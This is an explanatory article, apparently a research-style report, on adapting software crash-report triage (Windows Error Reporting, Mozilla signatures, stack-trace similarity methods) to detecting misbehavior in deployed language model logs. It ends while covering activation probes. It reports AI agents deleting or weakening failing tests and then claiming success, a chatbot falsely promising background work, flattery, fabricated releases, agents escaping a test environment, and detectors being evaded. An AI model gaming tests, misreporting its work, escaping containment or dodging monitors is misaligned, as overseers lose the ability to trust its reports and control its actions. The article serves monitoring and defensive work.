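# Triaging misbehavior across millions of deployed language model interactions

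## What does it mean to triage misbehavior, and why compare it with crash reports?

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when there are too many to treat. Software companies borrowed the word from medicine to describe how they group failure reports by the fault that caused them and choose what to repair first. A program that crashes on a customer's computer often sends its maker a short automatic report, and the makers of popular programs receive far more of these than their programmers could read. Microsoft has automated most of the sorting since 1999.

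Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now have a similar task. Their models sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for, such as wiping a user's data or reporting progress on a job they never started. These cases are scattered through enormous logs of mostly harmless use. Crash triage is an obvious source of methods because engineers have practiced it for more than two decades. It is unclear how far those methods transfer, though, since they rely on features of crashes that a conversation may not have.

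### What the two kinds of record contain

A crash report is the data a program sends its vendor after it fails, including the version, the type of error, a stack trace and sometimes a copy of memory. SciTools' *Understand crashed*, the help page for a code-analysis program, lists the operating system, build number, error message, exception code, loaded modules and stack. The user can also choose to send a "minidump", a small copy of the program's memory.

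The stack trace is the most useful part. It lists the functions that were running when the program failed, innermost first. Here is an invented one:

```
billing.dll!RoundTotal   +0x1c
billing.dll!AddTax       +0x88
billing.dll!PrintInvoice +0x204
shop.exe!Main            +0x51
```

The program failed inside RoundTotal. AddTax had called that function, PrintInvoice had called AddTax, and execution started in Main. The name before each exclamation mark is the module (the file that holds the code), and the number at the end is a position within the function. A programmer can open the source code at that spot without talking to the customer. If a thousand other customers hit the same fault, most of their reports will probably have the same top line, so a simple program can group them by that line alone.

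An interaction is one logged conversation or agent session, including any tool calls. (An agent is a model that acts through tools: it runs commands, edits files, searches the web.) The log holds the user's request, the model's replies, the commands it issued and whatever came back. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a rounding bug in a shop's refunds and to get the tests passing, a test being a small program that checks whether other code gives the right result. The invented tool log reads:

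```
run_tests   41 passed, 1 failed (test_refund_rounding)
edit_file   refunds.py: 3 lines changed
run_tests   41 passed, 1 failed (test_refund_rounding)
edit_file   test_refunds.py: 14 lines removed
run_tests   41 passed, 0 failed
```

The agent then tells the user that the bug is fixed and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but only because the 14 missing lines were the failing test. Refunds still round wrongly. No command returned an error, and the user says thanks and leaves. Each line of this log could also appear in a good session, since programmers do delete obsolete tests. To see the problem, a reader has to compare the request, the deletion and the closing message.

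Real agents do this, as Lee (2026) found in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* after reviewing 300 consecutive reports from a prototype in which several agents wrote, ran and repaired tests for a web application. After several failed attempts to repair one navigation test, an agent removed it from the suite, and the final report read "COMPLETED" with a 100% pass rate. In another group of tests, an agent replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that almost any value would satisfy. The study covers a single prototype and Lee gives no rate for either trick, so it is evidence that they happen but only a weak guide to how often.

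### Misbehavior, misuse and ordinary error

Misbehavior is an act or answer of a model that its developer or user did not intend and that does or could do harm. This definition does not depend on what goes on inside the model. Microsoft's *Debugging in the (Very) Large* similarly defines a software error as a single event in which a program's behavior differs from what the programmer intended, and it reserves the word "bug" for the root cause in the code, which may produce many errors. The same distinction is useful for models. A session in which a model deletes a test is an event, and its cause may lie in how the developer trained the model, but nobody can point to a faulty line of code.

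The words "or could" cover near misses, such as a deleted test that a colleague restores before the release. Near-miss reporting is also one of the design questions in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

In misuse, the user intends the harm. Misuse can be hard to distinguish from misbehavior. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. If the user went on to mislead someone with it, OpenAI would treat the case as misuse and might act against the account. Misbehavior calls for a change to the model instead, so a triage team needs to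 know which one it has found.

An ordinary error is a mistake that causes no harm worth pursuing, such as a clumsy translation or a wrong sum that the user spots at once. The boundary depends more on consequences than on the type of mistake. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user ambiguously asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The assistant guessed that the user meant whole rows and offered no backup, and the user reported losing everything. The same misreading would hardly deserve a second look if the user had asked to color some cells.

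### Scale

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) reported that Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's system for collecting and sorting crash reports, served a billion machines. A later version of the paper adds that about 60 servers could process well over 100 million reports a day.

The largest chatbots have reached a comparable number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a collective 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users. There are more chatbot interactions than crashes, because people use a chatbot far more often than their computers fail. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, cite a count of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year before. That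 count is now old, and one interaction may contain many messages.

The share of records that are failures probably matters more than the number of records. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes an Android app with tens of millions of daily users that produces roughly 300,000 raw crash reports a day. Software reduces these to about 3,000 groups, of which about 800 are large or serious enough for triage. Nobody has to check whether each of the 300,000 reports records a failure, whereas a model developer starts with a log in which most entries are fine.

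### The stages of triage

The work falls into seven stages, for crashes and for interactions alike:

1. Detect: find the cases where something went wrong. For interactions, a detector attaches a flag, a mark that an interaction may contain misbehavior, before anyone has confirmed it. The detector can be a reviewer model, a language model that reads another model's interactions and judges them against written criteria.
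2. Group: put together cases that seem to share a cause. Crash triage uses a signature, a short label that software computes from the report, and all reports with the same signature form a bucket. For interactions the usual unit is a cluster, a set of interactions whose descriptions are similar in meaning.
3. Count: establish how big each group is and whether it is growing. Windows' servers file a bug by themselves once failures of one type reach some level of statistical significance, as Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) explains.
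4. Confirm: make sure that a case is a real failure, if possible by making it happen again.
5. Rank: decide what comes first. Crash triage goes largely by the number of reports. For misbehavior, developers also assign a severity level, a grade of how harmful a case is or could be, which decides who looks at it and how soon. Sheahan had reviewer models score each issue from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe).
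6. Fix: change the code or, for a model, its training, its instructions or the software around it.
7. Check: find out whether the failure has stopped.

The order is looser in practice. One alarming case may go straight to a person before anybody has counted anything.

Detection is never perfect, and four terms help describe how well it works. Prevalence is the true share of interactions that contain a given behavior, whether or not a detector flags them. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that it flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real cases. People often confuse the last two because both involve false alarms. When a behavior is rare, a detector can flag only a tiny share of harmless interactions and still produce mostly false alarms.

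A crude detector might flag every session in which an agent removes lines from a test file. It would have near-perfect recall for deleted tests but poor precision, because most such deletions are legitimate. It could also miss an agent that weakened a check instead of deleting it.

### Earlier comparisons

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) proposed that users of an AI system submit short descriptions of how or why it failed, modeled on software bug reports. The researchers built a tool for exploring these reports and tried it with ten AI practitioners, using an image classifier that detects eyeglasses. They also identified two differences from software bug reports. A black-box model provides no evidence like a stack trace, and developers need many examples to establish that a model fails systematically, whereas a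 single bug report may be enough to fix a bug.

Users' complaints about a chatbot are comparable to bug reports that people write, which are weaker evidence than the ones machines send. Across several Microsoft products, a bug reported through Windows Error Reporting was 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to be fixed than one that a human reported directly. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* attributes this to what the reports contain. Automatic reports document the program's internal state, while human reports describe its outward symptoms, as complaints about a chatbot also do.

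People in industry have drawn the parallel more bluntly. Ben Hylak, co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop, wrote: "Regular software throws exceptions. But AI products fail silently." VentureBeat's *Is your AI app pissing off users or going off script* likened Raindrop to the error-tracking service Sentry, which now offers monitoring for AI agents itself. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the researcher Shayne Longpre similarly complains that AI companies' infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws "lags far behind" that of cybersecurity and software development. These comparisons are mostly about the need for better reporting and don't settle which parts of crash reporting would still work on conversations.

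### Four properties of crashes

Crash triage relies on four properties of crashes, and each may or may not hold for misbehavior.

When a program crashes, it stops, and the reporting software starts without anyone having to complain. Potts and Sudhof tested how often failures in conversation are similarly visible. They had a language model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the sign was clear, and the rest were mixed. "Failure" is much broader here than misbehavior, and many of these users wrote only one message, which left them little chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share drops to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. Failures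 were considerably rarer, but most were still invisible.

Some agent failures look like crashes. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) sorted bug reports about agents by symptom and counted 71 crashes and 108 silent errors, in which the agent seems to run normally but the result is wrong. The true proportion of silent errors is presumably higher, since the count includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported. Conventional software also fails quietly, as when a cloud service degrades while its monitors show it as healthy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) argues that agents are worse because they can cover a fault with fluent text. Its evidence is 22 incidents over eight weeks in one running system. In four of them, models turned material such as error logs and old alerts into confident fabrications, including software releases that did not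 exist.

A crash also leaves a structured trace, with the program, module and position in fixed fields that a machine can read. An interaction may leave a much longer record, but no field in it contains the cause. For silent errors, *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* notes that the evidence may be in the tool log, the changes to the user's files or the course of a long session.

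The same bug tends to leave the same trace, so counting identical labels comes close to counting occurrences of a bug. The two tricks Lee describes, deleting a test and weakening a check, suggest how this could fail for models. Lee traces both to one root cause, that the agent works toward a passing result and has no model of what the test is supposed to verify. But the two tricks would leave different logs, so their labels would not match.

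Finally, crash reports let a vendor check whether a fix worked. In 2007 a processor fault was crashing Windows machines, and within two days of the manufacturer's correction the number of reports had fallen to 20% of its peak. A drop in reports is safe evidence of a fix only because crashes are reported automatically and their traces can be compared. If a developer retrains a model that deletes tests and the number of flags then drops, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have switched to weakening the checks, which the detector does not catch.

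## How do software vendors group millions of crash reports into bugs?

A vendor cannot count, rank or fix bugs until it knows which crash reports belong to the same bug. Ideally, each group of reports, or bucket, would contain all the reports of exactly one bug. Microsoft's engineers write in *Debugging in the (Very) Large* that they know of no algorithm that achieves this. They rely instead on a large and growing set of hand-written rules, as does Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Researchers have also tried to measure directly how similar two stack traces are, at first with formulas and more recently with neural networks.

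### Windows Error Reporting

Windows Error Reporting can sort a crash twice, first on the user's machine and later on a server.

On the user's machine, Windows builds a label from what it has at hand. The label contains the name, version and build time of the program, the same three facts about the module that failed, and the position of the failing instruction within that module. Take the invented invoice crash again, in which RoundTotal failed inside billing.dll. Its label might be:

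```
shop.exe      version 2.1   built 2026-03-02
billing.dll   version 1.7   built 2026-02-20
position in billing.dll     0x4a1c
```

For most crashes, Microsoft receives only this label. In over 90% of cases, the server already has enough data about the error, so it just adds one to the bucket's count.

Most of the labeling rules split reports into more buckets (the paper calls these "expanding" heuristics). For example, because the label includes the version, bugs in two different versions can never share a bucket. But a bug that remains after an update also gets a new bucket.

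Without a rule to split them, reports of different bugs can end up in the same bucket. Windows XP, for example, could not tell which part of a frozen program the other parts were waiting for, so all hangs of one version of a program went into a single bucket. Later versions of Windows trace the chain of waiting to its source and use that source in the bucket's label.

A few rules, called "condensing" heuristics, merge reports instead. For example, Office's code contains many assertions, which are checks that report an error when something supposedly impossible happens. Each assertion has a permanent number that replaces the module information in the label, so its reports stay together even when the assertion moves to another place in the source.

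In a sample of 300 million reports, the labels produced 25 million buckets, an average of 12 reports per bucket. The most important part of the label was the position of the failing instruction, which accounted for 68% of the buckets.

The server's analysis needs more than a label. It works on a memory dump, using a debugger extension called !analyze, which by 2009 had grown to about 100,000 lines of code and some 500 heuristics. Its most important job is to decide which function to blame. It goes through the stack from the top and gives each frame (one line of the trace) a priority:

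| Priority | Kind of frame |
|---|---|
| 0 | Functions that are never the root cause, such as memcpy, which copies memory |
| 1 | The core of the operating system |
| 2 | Core device drivers |
| 3 | Other operating system code, such as the desktop shell |
| 4 | Most other code |
| 5 | Frames known to have caused an error, such as the caller of a failed assertion |

!analyze blames a frame only if its priority is higher than that of every frame above it. All four functions in the invoice trace have priority 4, so it blames RoundTotal, which is at the top. If RoundTotal had instead passed a bad address to memcpy and the crash had happened there, the label from the user's machine would name the module that contains memcpy, grouping the crash with others caused by many unrelated programming mistakes. On the server, !analyze would skip memcpy and still blame RoundTotal.

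Another rule replaces the position in the module with the name of the function. This merges crashes that had separate labels only because other code in the file had grown or shrunk. Other rules set aside crashes that seem to come from faulty hardware or corrupted files.

### One bug in many buckets, many bugs in one

If the rules merge too few reports, one bug ends up in several buckets, so it looks less common than it is and two programmers may investigate it separately. If they merge too many, a bucket contains several bugs and the rarer ones are easy to miss.

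Microsoft measured the first problem on a test version of Office 2010 that 9,000 of its internal users had installed. The table also shows how unevenly the reports fell into buckets. Microsoft calculated the two middle columns by ranking the buckets by size and dividing the reports into quarters.

| Program | Buckets that hold the top quarter of reports | Buckets that hold the last quarter | Reports in a second bucket for the same bug | Reports alone in their bucket |
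|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0.23% | 88.4% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Outlook | 0.06% | 93.1% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| PowerPoint | 0.11% | 91.4% | 30.6% | 6.2% |
| Word | 0.06% | 91.7% | 19.3% | 8.8% |

A quarter of Word's reports fell into about 0.06% of the buckets, while the last quarter was spread over more than 90% of them. The later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* adds that the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all reports. This concentration makes crash triage practical, because a team that fixes a few dozen bugs can remove a large share of its users' crashes. Three weeks into the test, the Office programmers had fixed bugs responsible for over 22% of the reports.

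The last two columns estimate the bucketing error. Microsoft counts every report that is alone in its bucket as misplaced, because in ten years of experience real bugs had always occurred more than once. The two columns add up to 37% for PowerPoint but only 18% for Outlook. The later version of the paper gives the 37% as if it applied to Office as a whole. The estimate may not be an upper bound, as Microsoft calls it, because a report counts as being in a second bucket only if a programmer has examined that bucket and recognized the bug. The estimate therefore misses duplicates in buckets that nobody examined, unless they were alone there.

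Because of this error, some of those thousands of tiny buckets are probably fragments of big bugs. If so, the reports are even more concentrated by bug than by bucket.

There is less evidence on the opposite error, putting several bugs in one bucket. Whenever Microsoft improved the rules in !analyze, it reran them on the previous six months of Windows kernel crashes and recorded how many changed buckets. The later paper concludes that up to 14% of the kernel crashes of 2008 had been in the wrong bucket. However, the original paper's monthly figures for that year range from 0.01% to 3.66% and add up to 14.35%. The 14% may therefore come from adding percentages that should have been averaged, which would give about 1.2%. This method finds only the mistakes that the new rules correct.

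Microsoft's engineers had reason to worry less about merging different bugs into one bucket than about splitting one bug across several. Once programmers fix the most common bug in a merged bucket, its reports stop coming and the next bug's reports stand out. Splitting has no similar remedy while the bug is still open. Vasiliev and colleagues at the software company JetBrains cite research on Firefox which found that bugs took longer to fix when their reports were spread over several buckets.

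### Mozilla's signatures

Firefox's users sent about 13,000 crash reports an hour in 2016. *TraceSim* (2022) works out that a "superhuman" who sorted one report every second would need 3.6 hours for each hour's intake. Mozilla's system, Socorro, does the sorting with a signature that programmers can read. Mozilla's *Signature Generation* describes five steps for code written in C or Rust:

1. Look for a "sentinel", a function that marks where the useful part of the stack begins, and ignore everything above it.
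2. Skip any frame on a list of irrelevant functions.
3. Reduce frames that Socorro knows only by their library file to the name of that file, and merge neighbors that have become identical.
4. Collect frames that are on a "prefix" list. Stop at the first frame that is not on the list, and include it.
5. Tidy up the names, add line numbers for a few functions, and join everything with vertical bars.

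Mozilla gives two reasons for calling a function irrelevant. Some functions have different names on different platforms and reveal little about the cause, such as the Windows function WaitForSingleObject, which has several variants. If Socorro kept them, the same bug would get different signatures on different machines. Other functions run only to handle a failure. When a Rust program panics (stops itself because of an error), the stack fills with frames from the code that handles the panic. These would look the same for any bug, so Mozilla made the functions that begin a panic into sentinels and starts the signature below them.

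The prefix list is for functions that are worth keeping but identify a bug poorly on their own. The signature of the invoice crash depends on how Mozilla's programmers would have classified its functions, assuming that Socorro knows their names:

| Classification | Signature |
|---|---|
| None of the functions is on a list | RoundTotal |
| RoundTotal is on the prefix list | RoundTotal \| AddTax |
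| RoundTotal and AddTax are on the prefix list | RoundTotal \| AddTax \| PrintInvoice |
| RoundTotal is on the irrelevant list | AddTax |

Suppose the shop's refund code also calls RoundTotal and crashes there. With no lists, both crashes have the signature RoundTotal. Grouping them is right if RoundTotal contains the bug. But if AddTax and the refund code have separate bugs that each pass bad values to RoundTotal, the crashes should be grouped separately, and RoundTotal should be on the prefix list. Nobody knows which is true when the first reports arrive.

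Other rules add information from outside the stack. One puts "OOM" in front of the signature when the program runs out of memory, and another marks crashes caused by bad hardware.

The lists need frequent updates. *Socorro signature generation overhaul and command line interface* (2017), a retrospective by one of Socorro's maintainers, estimates an average of one change a week, and Microsoft was adding rules to !analyze at about the same rate. New versions of Firefox, its libraries and the operating system alter the traces, so the same bug may produce a different-looking crash six months later.

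Until 2017 Mozilla had no convenient way to test a change to the lists. Reviewers looked it over, merged it and then tried it on a few crashes on a test server. The maintainer then built a tool that recomputes signatures for thousands of old crashes and shows which signatures change. One trial used around 17,000 reports of Firefox hanging during shutdown. Mozilla can also reprocess stored reports after a change, so it can correct a bad grouping as long as the original data still exist.

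### Comparing whole traces: ReBucket

A signature discards most of the stack. If one bug makes a program crash at slightly different points, the reports may get different signatures even though nearly all their frames match. In *ReBucket* (2012), Dang, Wu and colleagues proposed comparing whole traces. They assumed that the faulty function is usually near the top of the stack, and that functions shared by two related traces are at about the same depth in both.

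Their formula gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

```
              sum over matched functions of  e^(-c·m) × e^(-o·d)
similarity = ----------------------------------------------------
              sum over j = 0, 1, ..., n-1 of  e^(-c·j)
```

Here m is a matched function's distance from the top of the stack (the smaller distance, if the two traces differ), d is the difference between its distances in the two traces, and n is the number of frames in the shorter trace. The constant c sets how quickly frames lose importance further down the stack, and o sets the penalty for a function being at different depths. Matched functions must come in the same order in both traces, and the best possible matching is used. The published formula has one more term in the lower sum, so even two identical traces would score slightly below 1. Ending the sum at the last frame corrects this.

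Suppose a second customer's invoice includes a discount, which adds a function to the stack:

```
     Trace A         Trace B
0    RoundTotal      RoundTotal
1    AddTax          ApplyDiscount
2    PrintInvoice    AddTax
3    Main            PrintInvoice
4                    Main
```

Let c and o both be 0.5. The four matched functions contribute:

| Function | m | d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
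| RoundTotal | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1.000 |
| AddTax | 1 | 1 | 0.607 × 0.607 = 0.368 |
| PrintInvoice | 2 | 1 | 0.368 × 0.607 = 0.223 |
| Main | 3 | 1 | 0.223 × 0.607 = 0.135 |

The contributions add up to 1.726. The lower sum is 1 + 0.607 + 0.368 + 0.223 = 2.198, so the similarity is 1.726 / 2.198, or about 0.79. If the extra function had been at the top of trace B, all four matches would be one level apart and the similarity would fall to 0.61. A difference near the top therefore lowers the similarity more than one further down, as Dang and colleagues intended.

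ReBucket then puts each trace in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two traces is 1 minus their similarity, and the distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar traces, so a chain of slightly similar traces can't put unrelated crashes in the same bucket. Merging stops when the closest groups are farther apart than a set limit, and the remaining groups are the buckets. With a limit of 0.3, traces A and B would share a bucket, but the version with the extra function on top would not join them.

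The program sets the constants and the limit by trying many combinations on old reports and keeping the one that best reproduces developers' decisions about which reports had the same cause. The method still needs some manual knowledge, because before comparing reports it removes functions that the product team considers "immune" from blame.

Dang and colleagues tested ReBucket on crash data from five Microsoft products. Its average F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.88, and it did better overall than Windows Error Reporting's own bucketing. A product team reviewed 20 of the clusters and found 70% of them very meaningful. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and someone would still have had to spend time on the other 30%.

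### Adding word frequencies: TraceSim

ReBucket's formula gives all functions at the same depth the same weight. In the example, it makes no difference whether the extra function is ApplyDiscount, which few traces contain, or a logging function that almost all of them contain (unless the product team has declared the logging function immune). *TraceSim* (Vasiliev, Koznov and colleagues, 2020) gives rare functions more weight than common ones, a method borrowed from search engines, which weight words the same way.

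TraceSim multiplies two weights for each frame. The first is 1/i^α, where i is the frame's position from the top, starting at 1. The second depends on how rare the frame is. TraceSim takes the logarithm of the total number of traces divided by the number that contain the frame. For Main, which occurs in every trace, this is 0. A smooth function then converts the logarithm to a weight between 0 and 1. Two constants set where that function rises and how steeply, and TraceSim learns them and α from labeled examples.

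The program then computes an edit distance, the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one trace into the other. Inserting or deleting a frame adds its weight to the total, and replacing one frame with another adds the weights of both. To get the similarity, the program divides this distance by the total weight of the two traces and subtracts the result from 1. Turning trace A into trace B takes one insertion, so the distance is the weight of the extra function, which would be large for ApplyDiscount but close to zero for a logging function.

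Vasiliev and colleagues tested TraceSim on 6,431 pairs of reports from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Developers had judged that 3,087 of the pairs came from the same bug and 3,344 from different bugs. The researchers measured ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing would give 0.5. TraceSim scored 0.79 and ReBucket 0.70.

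Frequency mattered more than position. TraceSim's score fell to 0.69 without the frequency weights, but was still 0.76 without the position weights. An older method that uses word frequencies and ignores the order of frames also scored 0.76, well above ReBucket. The pairs may be harder than average, since they come from reports that developers had sorted by hand, and JetBrains' system sorts most reports automatically. This could partly explain why ReBucket, which had an F-measure of 0.88 at Microsoft, looks much weaker here, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

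### Learned methods

Both formulas match functions by name, so they miss similarities between functions with different names. Learned methods use a neural network to convert each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar traces.

*Stack Trace Deduplication* (Shibaev, Sushentsev and colleagues, 2024), also from JetBrains, describes a system that works in two stages. First, a network splits function names into smaller pieces, which helps with names that weren't in its training data, and computes an embedding of the new trace. The system uses the embedding to find the ten most similar old traces. A second network then compares the new trace with each of the ten, with every frame that occurs in both marked, and reranks them. If the best match scores above a threshold, the report joins that trace's category (JetBrains' word for a bucket). Otherwise it starts a new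 one.

In *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation*, Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues (2025) took a language model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on pairs of stack traces, so that its representations of duplicates moved closer together and those of other pairs moved apart.

Reports from Eclipse, a programming tool, illustrate the difficulty. Two of them have the same error type, the same top frame, and 27 consecutive frames in common further down, but developers assigned them to different bugs. The calls just below the top frame differ. Another two reports belong to the same bug even though one has an extra frame in the middle. Counting shared frames would wrongly group the first pair, and requiring identical traces would wrongly separate the second.

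Al Mamun and colleagues tested their method on public reports from four open-source projects. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks. A report scores 1 if the right bucket is first in the list of suggestions, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

| Method | NetBeans | Eclipse | Gnome | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBucket | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.551 | 0.620 |
| TraceSim (2022 version) | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.710 | 0.736 |
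| Al Mamun and colleagues | 0.771 | 0.791 | 0.742 | 0.786 |

The new method scores best in every comparison, but its lead over TraceSim is modest. The extra training on stack traces seems essential. Without it, the method scored 0.687 on NetBeans, slightly worse than TraceSim, so general knowledge of language was not enough to beat a good formula. The training requires thousands of old reports that people have sorted.

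### Unrealistic tests

Shibaev and colleagues argue that most earlier tests give little evidence of how a method would perform at a company. The tests usually measure whether a method assigns a report to the right existing category. A working system must also recognize reports that belong to no existing category and keep up with new reports as they arrive. They found only two earlier studies that had considered these requirements.

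Shibaev and colleagues also object to testing similarity models on reports whose traces exactly match earlier ones. JetBrains automatically puts such a report in the same category as its match, so the model never processes it. Including these reports can also make the results arbitrary, because some public datasets put identical traces in different categories. The team therefore left them out, sorted the remaining reports by date, and tested each method on the latest fifth, with all earlier reports available for comparison.

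The public datasets have a further weakness, which is that most of their categories contain a single report. JetBrains released a very different collection called SlowOps, with reports that its products send when an operation blocks the user interface for too long. The results for the two-stage system were:

| Dataset | Reports | Reports per category | Right category ranked first | Recognizing new categories (ROC AUC) |
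|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 15,293 | 3.99 | 65% | 0.75 |
| Eclipse | 55,968 | 1.17 | 75% | 0.86 |
| NetBeans | 65,417 | 1.26 | 52% | 0.72 |
| Gnome | 218,160 | 2.16 | 45% | 0.71 |
| SlowOps | 886,730 | 651.52 | 98% | 0.96 |

On the public datasets, the two-stage system's first choice was wrong for between a quarter and more than half of the reports that belonged to an existing category, though it still did better than every other method in the comparison. A general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI came close, scoring 62% on Ubuntu and 73% on Eclipse, but it took about a second per report, compared with 0.14 seconds for the two-stage system.

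SlowOps is an unusually easy dataset, so the 98% result doesn't show that the problem is solved. All its reports concern one type of error, and JetBrains' developers defined the categories by particular combinations of frames, so a method that compares frames is partly recovering the rule behind the labels. In the public datasets, people assigned the labels by deciding what the underlying problem was, which is closer to what a vendor wants to know. Those labels also have gaps, and a method loses points for finding a duplicate that developers overlooked.

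It is unclear which of the two learned systems is better. Al Mamun and colleagues could not include the JetBrains system in their comparison because they had problems reproducing its published code, and they divided the data differently from the JetBrains study. Their method ranked the right bucket first for 68% of NetBeans reports, compared with 52% in the JetBrains study, but the different test conditions could account for much of this gap.

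### Crashes from fuzzing

Fuzzing, which tests a program automatically with huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs, can trigger the same bug thousands of times. In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) collected over 300,000 inputs that crashed 14 programs. These crashes came from just 50 known bugs, an average of more than 6,000 inputs per bug. Counting only crashes with different traces would lower the total but could still overstate the number of bugs, because the same bug often leaves different traces when the program reaches it in different ways.

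Bucket size is also less informative in fuzzing. A large bucket of customer reports usually means that many people have the problem, although a single Windows computer sent 27,000 reports during a malware outbreak in 2007. A fuzzer makes many of its inputs by altering earlier ones, so a large bucket may only mean that the fuzzer produced many similar inputs.

Mozilla ran into the limits of signatures when fuzzing Firefox. A developer commented in its bug tracker that "simple stack based signatures do not work", especially for matching crashes from different sources. A colleague replied that Socorro's signatures already used more than the stack. Mozilla's fuzzing team built a more flexible system that can match part of a stack.

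Herter and colleagues instead used embeddings from an OpenAI model. For each crash, they separately embedded the full stack trace, the trace without function arguments, and the report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. They added the three embeddings together and grouped the results with a clustering program. This grouped crashes more accurately than hand-designed methods for comparing stack traces, and more accurately than some methods that need more detailed execution records.

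The clustering program can divide the same crashes into many small clusters or a few large ones, so GPTrace tries many settings. It discards the groupings that score poorly on standard measures of cluster quality and picks the one with the fewest clusters from the rest. Herter and colleagues accept that this may hide a bug inside a larger cluster. They argue that every additional cluster is potential work for a person, and that a hidden bug will probably turn up again when the fuzzer runs on the repaired program.

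## How is misbehavior detected when nothing crashes?

Crash grouping starts from reports that computers send automatically. Misbehavior rarely triggers such a report, so the developer has to find the case in the log, or somebody has to notice it and complain. Developers use several kinds of signal, from rating buttons to other language models, and each misses many cases.

### What people notice

The simplest signal is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Ratings cost the developer almost nothing, but users can only rate what they can see at the time. The user in the invented refund case left satisfied and would probably have given a good rating.

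Ratings also favor answers that please users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a self-described furious opinion piece, blames the flattery on training with these ratings. If so, the ratings were a poor way to detect the flattery, because users had been approving of it.

Complaints within a conversation are more informative. Sheahan describes a case in which ChatGPT promised a user that it would do some work in the background, which it could not do. The user waited for hours and grew more frustrated until ChatGPT admitted this. Sheahan's method uses reasoning models to search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, whether or not the user says what is wrong. The models then consider whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change. The search covers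 only conversations that users' settings allow OpenAI to use to improve its models.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as other conversations to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a real but weak signal of a violation. If the mood worsened in one conversation in ten, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations, and the rest would be in conversations where the user seemed content.

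In some of these cases, the harm would fall on somebody outside the conversation, as with the gift-card message. A scammer who gets a persuasive message has no reason to be unhappy, and the victim never talks to the chatbot. Sheahan's reviewer models picked out the gift-card message because the user's pleas to another person for money looked like signs of the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch".

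Employees are better placed than most users to recognize odd behavior, and they can usually share the whole session. In a pilot report on the risks from its models, Anthropic (2025) lists safeguards that include informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use, automatic monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, and a way for outside users to report problems. OpenAI found that its automatic monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because it included only cases conspicuous enough for busy employees to notice.

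Through public posts, developers hear from people who have no other way to report problems or who aren't users. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, announced a break-in on July 16, 2026. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's first alert leading to that discovery came three days after the announcement. Posts also reveal small changes that affect many users. Sheahan used models to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less colloquial in tone. Users on social media had already been calling it less warm. However, posts arrive after the harm, often without the full conversation, and funny or shocking failures spread more easily than dull ones.

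### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

A keyword rule flags any log that contains specific text. It is fast, takes little compute and is easy to check, and it works well when the behavior always leaves that text in the log. For instance, an agent that contacts a website normally leaves the site's address in its tool log.

Most misbehavior has no such fixed wording. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked about a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT confidently described a different, weaker one somewhere else, then repeated the mistake each time the user questioned it. No word in those answers is suspicious, and a correct answer would have used much the same vocabulary. Rules for conversations also have to work in every language users write in.

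A trained classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labeled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as help with a cyberattack. It can recognize wording that isn't on any keyword list. But it learns only the categories its developer thought to label, and it needs enough examples of each, which the developer doesn't have for a behavior they have never seen.

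### Probes that read activations

Unlike rules and classifiers, which work on text, a probe works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A model may represent what it is doing, such as cheating on a test, in a recognizable pattern of activations even when its text looks innocent.

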